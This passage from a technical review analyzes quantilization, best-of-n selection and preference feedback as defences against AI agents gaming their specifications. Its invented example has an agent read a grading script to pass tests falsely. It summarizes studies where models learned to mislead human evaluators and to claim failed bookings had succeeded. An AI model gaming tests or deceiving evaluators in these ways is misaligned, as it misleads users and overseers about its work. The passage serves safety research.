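| Situation | q | Gaming (%) | Limit on gaming from the bound (%) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
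|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the grading script | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Before reading the grading script | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Before reading the grading script | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| After reading the grading script | 1 | 60 | 60 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| After reading the grading script | 0.5 | 100 | None | 1.00 | 0 |

The bound holds in every row but offers little protection. When exploits score highest, the quantilizer games as often as the bound allows, and any q below 1 makes the software worse. Once the agent has read the script, the bound at q = 0.5 is 120 percent, so it rules out no rate of gaming.

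Quantilization looks much better when exploits are rare and honest work varies in quality. Suppose the reference policy games the tests once in 10,000 attempts, while one attempt in ten honestly repairs the whole fault and passes 99 of 100 tests. The rest are partial repairs, as before. A maximizer would game the tests every time. A 0.1-quantilizer would make a complete repair 99.9 percent of the time and game the tests 0.1 percent of the time, which raises the average true value from 0.64 to 0.99.

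### Choosing q

*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys theoretical problems for agents that are part of the world they act on. It objects that a designer has no obvious way to choose the trusted distribution, estimate its average error or decide how much risk to accept. It also warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

In the example with rare exploits, the gaming rate is 1 percent at q = 0.01 and 10 percent at q = 0.001, and at q = 0.0001 the quantilizer games every time. As q decreases over that range, the average proxy score rises from 0.990 to 1.00, while the true value falls from 0.98 to 0. A designer who tuned q to raise the proxy score would therefore set it too low.

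If the designer knows that the proxy overstates the true value by c on average under the reference policy, and will accept an average overstatement of r, then q should be c/r. The designer could estimate c by auditing a sample of the reference policy's runs. If 300 runs contain no exploit, the true exploit rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, so a 0.1-quantilizer would game the proxy in at most about 10 percent of runs. But an audit misses exploits the auditor doesn't recognise, and it applies only to the kind of situation the auditor sampled. In the invented example, reading one file raises the average overstatement from 0.1 to 0.6.

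### When the proxy can be too low

The guarantee assumes that costs are never negative, so in its simplest form it requires a proxy that never understates the true value. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes the case where the proxy can understate it. Carey splits the true value into an explicit reward U, which the agent receives, and an unwritten implicit reward I, which is the proxy gap in the notation used earlier. He assumes that human demonstrations convey what the explicit reward leaves out well enough that I averages at least −k across them.

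If I can never exceed some ceiling c, a quantilizer's true value is on average at least

E[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

where E[U] is its average explicit reward. The last term is the price of a proxy that can be too low. To see why it is needed, suppose half of a programmer's solutions contain excellent documentation, worth 1 point that the tests don't measure, and the other half contain a security hole that costs 1 point. The average gap is 0, so the demonstrations look perfectly sound. If the solutions with the hole happen to pass slightly more tests, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only those and loses the full point. MIRI's announcement mentions the same weakness, noting that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

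Which method has the best worst case depends on which kind of error the designer can limit.

| What the designer can assume about the proxy | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It understates the true value by at most a fixed amount | Quantilization |
| It overstates the true value by at most a fixed amount | Either pure imitation or pure maximization |
| Neither error has a limit | Pure imitation |

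Carey also proves that a method has no guarantee if it can take an action that never occurs in the demonstrations. Some methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrator therefore have no guarantee, because a large enough reward can make them choose an action the demonstrator would never take.

A test suite scored from 0 to 1 is a fairly favourable case, because neither error can exceed 1 if the true value has the same range. The quantilizer's guarantee then applies, but another policy may have a stronger one. In the invented example with common exploits, copying the reference policy guarantees a true value of 0.54, a 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 0.48, and a maximizer guarantees nothing above 0.

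### Results in small environments

Carey tested quantilization in three simple environments, each with a faulty reward. In Mountain Car, the agent should reach a finish line quickly but earns reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling but earns reward for leaning at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the agent earns reward for the game's score but should not raise it by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

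He collected people's attempts at each task, kept the fraction q that scored highest on the faulty reward, and trained a small neural network to imitate them. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the attempts and used reinforcement learning to maximize the faulty reward.

The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three environments. The maximizers had parked on the right-hand hill in one, leaned forward until the robot fell over in another, and trapped the ball in the third. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. The results therefore don't fully support Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

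The theory also did not reliably predict where the method would work. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, but quantilization did best in Hopper. One reason may be that the pinball dataset held only 380 games, which left a 0.01-quantilizer about four to learn from. Another may be that the guarantee applies to exact sampling from the top share, which a trained network only approximates.

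An earlier gridworld experiment gave a clearer result in a simpler setting. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, placed up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 on a grid, along with one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high visible reward and a low true one. A quantilizing agent earned about the same visible reward and a much higher true reward, though with much more variation. This is what arithmetic predicts, since with four goal tiles, an agent that picked one of the five tiles with the highest visible reward at random and stayed there would average a true reward of 0.72, but would get either 0.9 or nothing in any given run.

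In that gridworld, only one attractive option was corrupt, and the agent could settle on a good option and stay there. A language-model agent makes a long series of choices, and an exploit may be spread over many of them.

### Quantilizing steps or whole runs

If software quantilizes each step of a run separately, the bound gets worse with every step, because the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. At q = 0.5, each step can become twice as likely, so a run of 20 steps can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely.

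In the worst case, quantilizing each step separately can make a rare exploit certain. For example, an exploit might take 20 ordinary commands, each of which the reference policy would choose half the time, so the reference policy completes it about once in a million runs. If each command falls in the better-scoring half, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 completes the exploit every time, although no single step looks unusual. Total expected harm stays within 1/q times the reference policy's when the harm comes from individual steps that don't affect one another, but an agent's steps do affect one another, as when it reads the grading script early on and uses it later.

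To keep the overall factor to 10 over 20 steps, the designer would need q = 0.89 at each step, which discards the worst 11 percent of actions. Over 200 steps, the same limit would allow discarding only about 1 percent at each step. Sampling by step also requires a score for each step, and a test suite doesn't measure whether opening a particular file was useful.

Quantilizing whole runs avoids both problems. The software samples n complete runs from the reference policy, scores them, and picks one at random from the best m, so it doesn't need to list every possible run. A run with probability π_ref under the reference policy appears among the samples nπ_ref times on average, and the software picks each copy with probability at most 1/m. The run's final probability is therefore at most n/m times π_ref, and the bound holds exactly with q = m/n. Setting m to 1 gives best-of-n selection, which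 always keeps the highest-scoring run.

Quantilizing over complete runs requires many of them. Choosing from the best 10 of 100 runs could take 25 hours of agent time for one task, if each run takes up to fifteen minutes as in Thaman's experiments. The software must also be able to reset the environment so that each run starts from the same state. This is practical for a coding task in a sandbox, but not for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because the discarded runs would have real consequences too.

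Even in a sandbox, the bound covers only the run that the software selects. If any of the 100 runs escapes, it causes harm even if the software doesn't select it. Whole-run sampling can therefore reduce the harm from a gamed result while increasing the chance of an escape.

### Kosoy's version for sequences

There is a middle way between these two, which allows for harm that accumulates over a run without treating every sequence of actions as a separate case. In Vanessa Kosoy's version, the agent moves between a finite number of states, and some states carry a penalty that the designer doesn't know. The agent uses the policy that maximizes

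E[R] − η · maxₛ Z(s)/Z_ref(s)

Here E[R] is the average reward and η is the reference policy's average hidden penalty. Z(s) is the share of time the new policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and Z_ref(s) is the same share for the reference policy. In the worst case, the penalty falls entirely on the state where Z(s)/Z_ref(s) is largest, so only that ratio matters. If the new policy visits a state that the reference policy never reaches, the ratio is infinite.

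This resembles the proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to compare how often two policies visit each state, but it limits the worst ratio instead of an average. It also gives a sensible result on the invented test suite, where η is 0.1 before the agent reads the script. Each extra percentage point of gaming would add 0.004 to the average proxy score and 0.01 to the worst-case penalty, so the best choice is to leave the reference policy unchanged.

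Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that an algorithm can find the best policy exactly in polynomial time, so the computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. She had earlier proved this for approximate solutions. However, that size includes the number of states, and almost every transcript of a language-model agent is a separate state. If a designer grouped transcripts into a manageable number of types, a type that looks ordinary could contain an exploit.

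### Which model to trust

These guarantees are all relative to the reference policy, and the obvious choice for that policy may be the same agent that is gaming the specification. In Thaman's experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9 percent of cases. Quantilizing it at q = 0.1 would guarantee nothing about its exploit rate, because the upper bound would be ten times the original rate, which is more than 100 percent.

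DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases and was almost as successful at the tasks. With V3 as the reference policy, a 0.1-quantilizer would use exploits at most 6 percent of the time. But Thaman's confidence interval for V3 goes up to 2.6 percent, which would raise that bound to 26 percent, nearly twice R1-Zero's rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, but its true rate could be up to 1.3 percent, which would make the bound 13 percent. A designer would need a far larger audit to justify a small q.

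Another candidate is a model trained only to predict text. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting such a model to describe how a good person would do the task, sampling several answers, and returning the one with the highest score. The essay points out that the model might instead describe how someone who wrongly believes they are good would do it.

A model like this may also be too weak for the job. Selection can find an honest solution only if the reference policy sometimes produces one. If one run in 1,000 solves the task honestly, q has to be about 0.001 for the quantilizer to choose mostly from runs that solve the task. If the model also games the tests in one run in 10,000, the quantilizer could game them up to 10 percent of the time at that setting. The designer needs a model that solves the task honestly much more often than it games it, which is a stricter requirement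 than a low exploit rate.

A model that imitates careful programmers would be a more trustworthy base distribution. If it gives gaming a probability of 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a 0.1-quantilizer can game in up to 1 percent of attempts, whereas a KL budget of 6.9 nats would let the agent game every time. But the limit depends on the probability the model gives to gaming in the current situation, so Cohen and colleagues' argument about unprecedented events applies here too.

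### Delegating to a maximizer

*Embedded Agency* also objects that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep using quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. It might create a maximizer to do the work instead.

According to MIRI's announcement, if the reference policy would rarely delegate to a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, however well the plan scores. This argument is convincing for drastic plans, but less so for a coding agent's everyday work. Programmers often write scripts that try thousands of settings and keep whichever gets the best result. A reference policy that imitates them will do the same, so the agent could run an unrestricted search against the tests using only ordinary commands.

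Putting the quantilizer in software outside the model helps somewhat, because the agent doesn't apply the rule itself and so can't abandon it. But the software controls only which run is chosen, not what the agent's programs do during a run.

### No test on language-model agents

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a quantilizer on a language-model agent. The case for using one on such agents rests on the proofs and on results from a few games and gridworlds. *Quantilization*, an entry in an online forum's reference pages last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

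Quantilization may not require training, because software can apply it to the completed runs of a fixed model. The closest experiments also choose between samples at run time, but they use a different rule, which favours high-scoring samples without always taking the top one. This makes a single overrated sample less likely to decide the outcome. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how to tune the strength of this preference for language models, using examples for which the true reward is known.

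*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection from 75 candidate actions on models that turn images and instructions into actions. Without selection, the models completed tasks safely 43.8 percent of the time. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. These results suggest moderate selection can help even when the score is imperfect. However, unlike quantilization, this method has no fixed cutoff at a share q, and it chose between single actions rather than long runs.

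## Best-of-n selection among agent runs

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, whereas a quantilizer picks at random from a top-scoring fraction. Developers use best-of-n to raise success rates, not to prevent gaming. Selection happens at run time and leaves the model's weights fixed, but it in effect optimizes the outputs users receive for the grader's score.

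Best-of-n selection can choose an output that games the specification even if no attempt was meant to. Suppose ten honest attempts at a program all contain mistakes, and one mistake happens to make a broken function return the values needed to pass the tests. Only that attempt passes, so the selector keeps it.

### How far selection moves the policy

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

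KL(πₙ‖π_ref) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

where πₙ is the policy that best-of-n produces from the reference policy. Earlier papers had treated the two sides as equal.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy equals ln n − (n − 1)/n in an idealized case where no two outputs tie and each has negligible probability. If we replace each output's proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, the percentiles are uniform under the reference policy, and the highest of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, or ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u]. Since E[ln u] is −1/n, this equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

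The formula is a good approximation when scores don't tie and n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. In other cases it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

Test scores often tie, as they do in the invented test suite, and the table assumes that the selector breaks ties at random. The reference policy games in 10 percent of attempts, so a batch of n attempts contains a gamed one with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Whenever the batch contains a gamed attempt, the selector returns one.

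| n | Gaming, best-of-n (%) | Gaming, quantilizer at q = 1/n (%) | KL, best-of-n (nats) | Upper bound on KL (nats) | True value, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 65 | 100 | 0.89 | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| 100 | Almost 100 | 100 | 2.30 | 3.62 | 0.00 |

Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the quantilizer's cost bound also applies to it, with q = 1/n. In this example, best-of-n returns a gamed attempt less often than the quantilizer does, by 1 percentage point at n = 2 and 35 points at n = 10. This is because some batches contain several gamed attempts, of which best-of-n can return only one, and others contain none.

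The quantilizer does better than best-of-n when exploits are rare. In the earlier example, the reference policy games once in 10,000 attempts and honestly repairs the whole fault once in ten. At n = 10, both methods game about 0.1 percent of the time. But 35 percent of batches of ten contain no complete repair, so best-of-10 averages a true value of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the quantilizer.

### Why true value rises and then falls

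A larger n at first makes up that difference in the example with rare exploits, but eventually it does harm.

| n | Gaming (%) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 57 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Up to about 57 attempts, extra attempts help mostly by making it more likely that one is a complete repair. Beyond that, almost every batch already contains a complete repair, and only exploits can score higher. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in true quality when they trained policies on a reward model.

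*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares the fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. It also shows when a larger n stops helping. A small increase in n shifts probability from outputs below the percentile e^(−1/n) to those above it, which is the 90th percentile at n = 10 and the 99th at n = 100. As n grows, selection therefore depends on how well the proxy ranks a smaller and smaller group of top scorers.

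The paper's main theorem states that, as n grows, the average true value either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. This seems too strong for an arbitrary true value. Suppose only two groups of outputs are correct, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.01 percent. Best-of-n then selects a correct output 49 percent of the time at n = 1, 93 percent at n = 6, about 6 percent at n = 500 and over 99 percent at n = 50,000. A single peak does follow if true value rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after that.

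The proposed method, HedgeTune, calculates the n at which the true score of the selected output peaks. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and a developer might collect the true scores once from a stronger but more expensive judge. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks output i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is the proxy score. The choice is uniformly random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. HedgeTune sets λ to the value at which the true score and the proxy percentile are no longer correlated among the selected outputs.

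In a synthetic test, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The proxy score matched the true score except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. When this reversal affected the top 5 percent of responses, tuned soft selection produced about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

A second test used a large reward model to supply the true scores and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. Tuned soft selection reached the peak true score and avoided the decline. Where higher proxy scores always went with lower true scores, the best setting was λ = 0. These results depend on a calibration set that resembles later use, and an agent may encounter exploits that the set doesn't contain.

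### Penalties on unusual answers

Another approach is to keep choosing the top scorer but correct the scores first. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar responses, on the grounds that a reward model is least reliable there. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. Its prediction error on a new response serves as the measure of unfamiliarity, so the selector maximizes

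r̂(x, y) − λα(x, y)

where r̂ is the reward model's score, α is the prediction error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
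|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 percent at a smaller n and then fell. The penalty prevented the fall and slightly raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

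Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. An exploit that follows the usual format and appears in one attempt in ten, as in the invented test suite, could look quite familiar.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, compared several other penalties. They generated 128 responses per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and selected among them with five proxy reward models. A sixth reward model provided the true score. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and two sets about helpfulness and harmlessness. The results are win rates against plain best-of-n, so 50 percent means no difference.

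One penalty favours responses that resemble the other samples, as measured by Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It won 62.2 percent of comparisons in its best case, but between 49.0 and 52.5 percent in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and proxy. The best result came with a proxy whose correlation with the true score was only 0.09. With that proxy, even a random response beat best-of-n 52.7 percent of the time.

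A simpler penalty on short responses scored between 49.9 and 54.8 percent. A method that samples from the KL-regularized policy, the run-time counterpart of KL-regularized training, scored far lower, between 1.4 and 42.3 percent. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the reference model's probabilities were a poor guide to quality, partly because that model gives shorter responses higher probability. With the most accurate proxy, none of the penalties improved much on plain best-of-n.

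### Coverage by the reference policy

Selection can only return what the model produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this through coverage. If π* is a policy that does the task well, its coverage coefficient is

C = E[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]

averaged over the outputs of π*. A low C means that the reference policy often produces good outputs. If π* reproduces only the one run in 1,000 in which the reference policy solves a task, C is 1,000.

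Let ε² be the average squared error of the proxy on the reference policy's outputs. For scores between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most roughly

C/n + √(nε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good output likelier. The second grows as more samples turn up errors in the proxy. In the example with rare exploits, ε² is 0.0001 and the second term is 0.03 at n = 10. With common exploits, ε² is 0.1 and the term is already 1 at n = 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

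Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n loses at least about ε^(2/3) for every n, although the best possible method would lose only about ε when C is small. At ε = 0.01, that is roughly 0.05 instead of 0.01. In these cases C is low on average, but π* produces some outputs far more often than the reference policy does. If there are no such outputs, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. According to Huang and colleagues, this includes tasks where an answer is either right or wrong.

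An alternative rule accepts an output with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. Unlike a quantilizer, which treats all outputs above its cutoff alike, this rule still favours higher scores. For a given setting, drawing more samples can't push the loss above a fixed bound.

The test used 8,192 samples per question and Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. On GSM8K with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with a single sample, while the alternative left it about the same. With the largest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percent, best-of-n by slightly more. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the alternative by using its best setting.

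### Choosing among whole runs

These experiments all selected among single answers. An agent's output is a whole run, and *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of selector for coding agents. A run-level selector waits until all n runs have finished, so it can't steer an agent away from a bad command. A step-level selector compares several candidate actions before each step and picks the best one to carry out.

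As with quantilization, selecting at every step can move the policy much further from the reference than selecting once among complete runs. Choosing among four complete runs allows a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats, but choosing among four candidates at each of 200 steps allows up to 127 nats.

The selector may be a test suite, a reward model that gives a score, or a judge model that reads the work and explains its verdict. *SWE-Critix* (2026) also separates selectors that judge the outcome from those that judge the process. *R2E-Gym* (2025) compares tests with trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Both kinds improved results as the number of runs grew. But for most problems, fewer than 20 percent of the tests helped distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, and a few generated tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The trained models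 could rely on superficial cues instead of checking whether the code worked.

A selector given only the final result can't detect an exploit that leaves no trace in it. The agent in Thaman's study that copied correct identifiers from the grader's file would tie with one that had found them honestly. An invented accuracy figure is worse, because the agent can make it higher than any honest result. The full transcript would show both exploits, but the selector would still have to recognise them.

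### How often the selected run is a false success

As of October 2026, no study appears to have measured how often selection among coding-agent runs returns one that passes without solving the task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for estimating it when the selector picks at random among the runs that a verifier accepts. The chance of ending up with a correct run is

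(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a run and a is the chance that a run is both correct and accepted. The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so success can't exceed a/s, the share of accepted runs that are correct.

Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 10 percent of runs and passes by gaming in 1 percent. About 9 percent of accepted runs are then false successes, regardless of n. On a harder task, the agent might solve it honestly in only 0.1 percent of runs but still game it in 1 percent. A developer who makes 100 runs then has a 6 percent chance of accepting a correct run, a 61 percent chance of accepting a false success, and a 33 percent chance that no run passes.

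Experiments on short programs support the concern about hard tasks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models try again until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked it against a much larger set. Weaker models produced more false passes, and false passes were more common on problems that took more attempts. With a penalty for false passes, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Most false passes were fragile code that the ordinary tests were too limited to catch, so they are weak evidence about deliberate gaming.

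The closest figure for agents comes from Iyengar's analysis of runs on SWE-bench Verified. Given a randomly drawn pair of one correct and one incorrect run on the same task, the verifier scores the correct run higher 75 percent of the time, so a selector choosing between the two would return the wrong one in a quarter of cases. It would err more often if a single correct run had to outscore many incorrect ones.

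Adding judges doesn't reliably help, because their mistakes overlap. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 90 percent of the time, and half of all wrong answers are each accepted by 70 percent of judges, and the rest by none. One judge accepts 35 percent of wrong answers, but a very large panel voting by majority accepts 50 percent. The panel also accepts nearly all correct answers, but that increase is proportionally smaller, so a larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong. Iyengar found this pattern on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

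### Gaming by the selector and by the agent

A false success can occur because the selector picks a run with a lucky error or because the agent worked out an exploit. Softer selection can remove only the false successes that selection added. In the invented test suite, 60 percent of the agent's runs game the tests once it has read the grading script. Best-of-10 then returns a gamed run almost every time, and choosing at random still returns one 60 percent of the time. Penalties on unusual answers could even backfire, because honest runs are now the unusual ones.

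A developer can tell how much gaming comes from the agent and how much from selection by comparing the exploit rate among all runs with the rate among selected runs. At n = 10, before the agent reads the script, the rate is 10 percent among all runs and 65 percent among selected runs, so selection accounts for most of the gaming. After the agent reads the script, the rates rise to 60 percent and nearly 100 percent, and the agent accounts for most of it.

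A monitor that discards suspicious runs before selection addresses both sources, but a strict selector can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose the monitor catches half of the gamed runs, roughly in line with the 42 to 65 percent detection rates Zhong and colleagues reported, and never flags an honest one. If the agent has read the script, best-of-10 among the remaining runs still returns a gamed one 97 percent of the time, because a single missed exploit is enough to win. Choosing at random among the remaining runs reduces that to about 43 percent.

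## Human preference feedback on long agent runs

Selecting among runs requires a score, and for many tasks nobody can write down a good one. Human preference feedback relies instead on people recognising good work when they see it. Developers mostly use it in training, where people's judgements change the model's weights. People can also review a run while it happens or before anyone accepts its result, without changing the weights.

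### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily specify or demonstrate, such as having a robot scramble an egg. A designer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could game a rough definition.

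In their method, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy acting in its environment and says which clip in each pair is better, or that the two are equally good. The reward model learns from these judgments while the policy trains on the reward model's predictions, so people keep judging new behaviour as the policy changes.

The reward model r̂ gives a number to every step of a clip. The Bradley–Terry formula turns those numbers into the probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ²:

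P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) / [exp(Σ r̂(σ¹)) + exp(Σ r̂(σ²))]

Each sum adds up the predicted rewards over one clip, and the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. It is 50 percent when they are equal, 73 percent with a lead of 1, and 95 percent with a lead of 3. Training adjusts r̂ to make people's choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, since people make occasional mistakes even when one clip is much better.

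The method needed little human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand for the same task, but the resulting flip was less elegant.

But the policy learns to produce whatever looks right to the evaluator, which is why the simulated robot hand described earlier hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The evaluators could then see the exploit and mark it down, so the researchers didn't have to change the learning algorithm.

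### How often evaluators must notice an exploit

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much depends on evaluators noticing. In the invented test-suite example, suppose people compare gamed attempts with honest partial repairs. Those who notice the exploit prefer the honest repair, and those who don't prefer the gamed attempt, because it passes every test. If they notice it with probability d, the reward model that best fits their choices gives the gamed attempt a lead of

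ln((1 − d)/d)

The table shows this lead and the gaming rate of the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.4. The reference policy games in 10 percent of attempts, as before.

| Evaluators who notice the exploit (%) | Reward lead of the gamed attempt | Gaming after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.85 | 48 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 70 | −0.85 | 1.3 |
| 90 | −2.20 | 0.05 |

Preference training reduces gaming here only if evaluators notice the exploit more than half the time. Below that rate, it increases gaming. The calculation also assumes that the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of attempt, which it couldn't do if its only input were the test results.

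### One verdict on hundreds of steps

An evaluator can see everything that happens in a two-second clip, but an agent's run may contain hundreds of commands, and reading all of it is often impractical. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, includes runs of a million tokens, each of which would take a person roughly 50 hours to read at an ordinary speed. Evaluators therefore tend to judge the final product or the agent's summary, either of which may leave out the exploit.

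A single verdict also covers every choice in the run. If an agent reads the grading script at step 12 of 200 and then does mostly good work, a favourable verdict raises the predicted reward for the whole run, including step 12. The reward model can learn that reading the script was bad only if evaluators consistently mark down runs that include it. Some exploits also take expertise to notice. A reviewer without machine learning experience may not realise that an accuracy score is high because the training and test data share records.

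### Learning to convince the evaluator

Two studies from 2024 examined what models learn when evaluators miss things. Both used models that are now old and small, and neither used long agent runs.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. The table gives the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct.

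| Task | Reward used in training | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of people's judgements on similar questions | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions | Model of people's general chat preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests.

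Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, considerably weakens the question-answering results. They examined the original code and found that the reward models never received the passage the question was about. The model being trained received so little of the passage that 86 to 88 percent of questions were unanswerable. It could therefore still learn to sound right, but not to answer correctly.

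They repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, with no sign of gaming. They attribute the original gaming entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the gaming didn't return, so the change of model or another change to the set-up must have mattered too. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

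The programming result holds up better, though the experiment's software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. The training reward came from two simple tests, not a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The result suggests that training a model to pass a weak check can also help it win approval from people who use a similar check.

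In the other study, evaluators could not see what the model had done. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

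In a therapy setting, some users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 percent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their conversations and behaved normally with everyone else. An evaluator who sampled conversations at random would probably have missed this.

Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from making them, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

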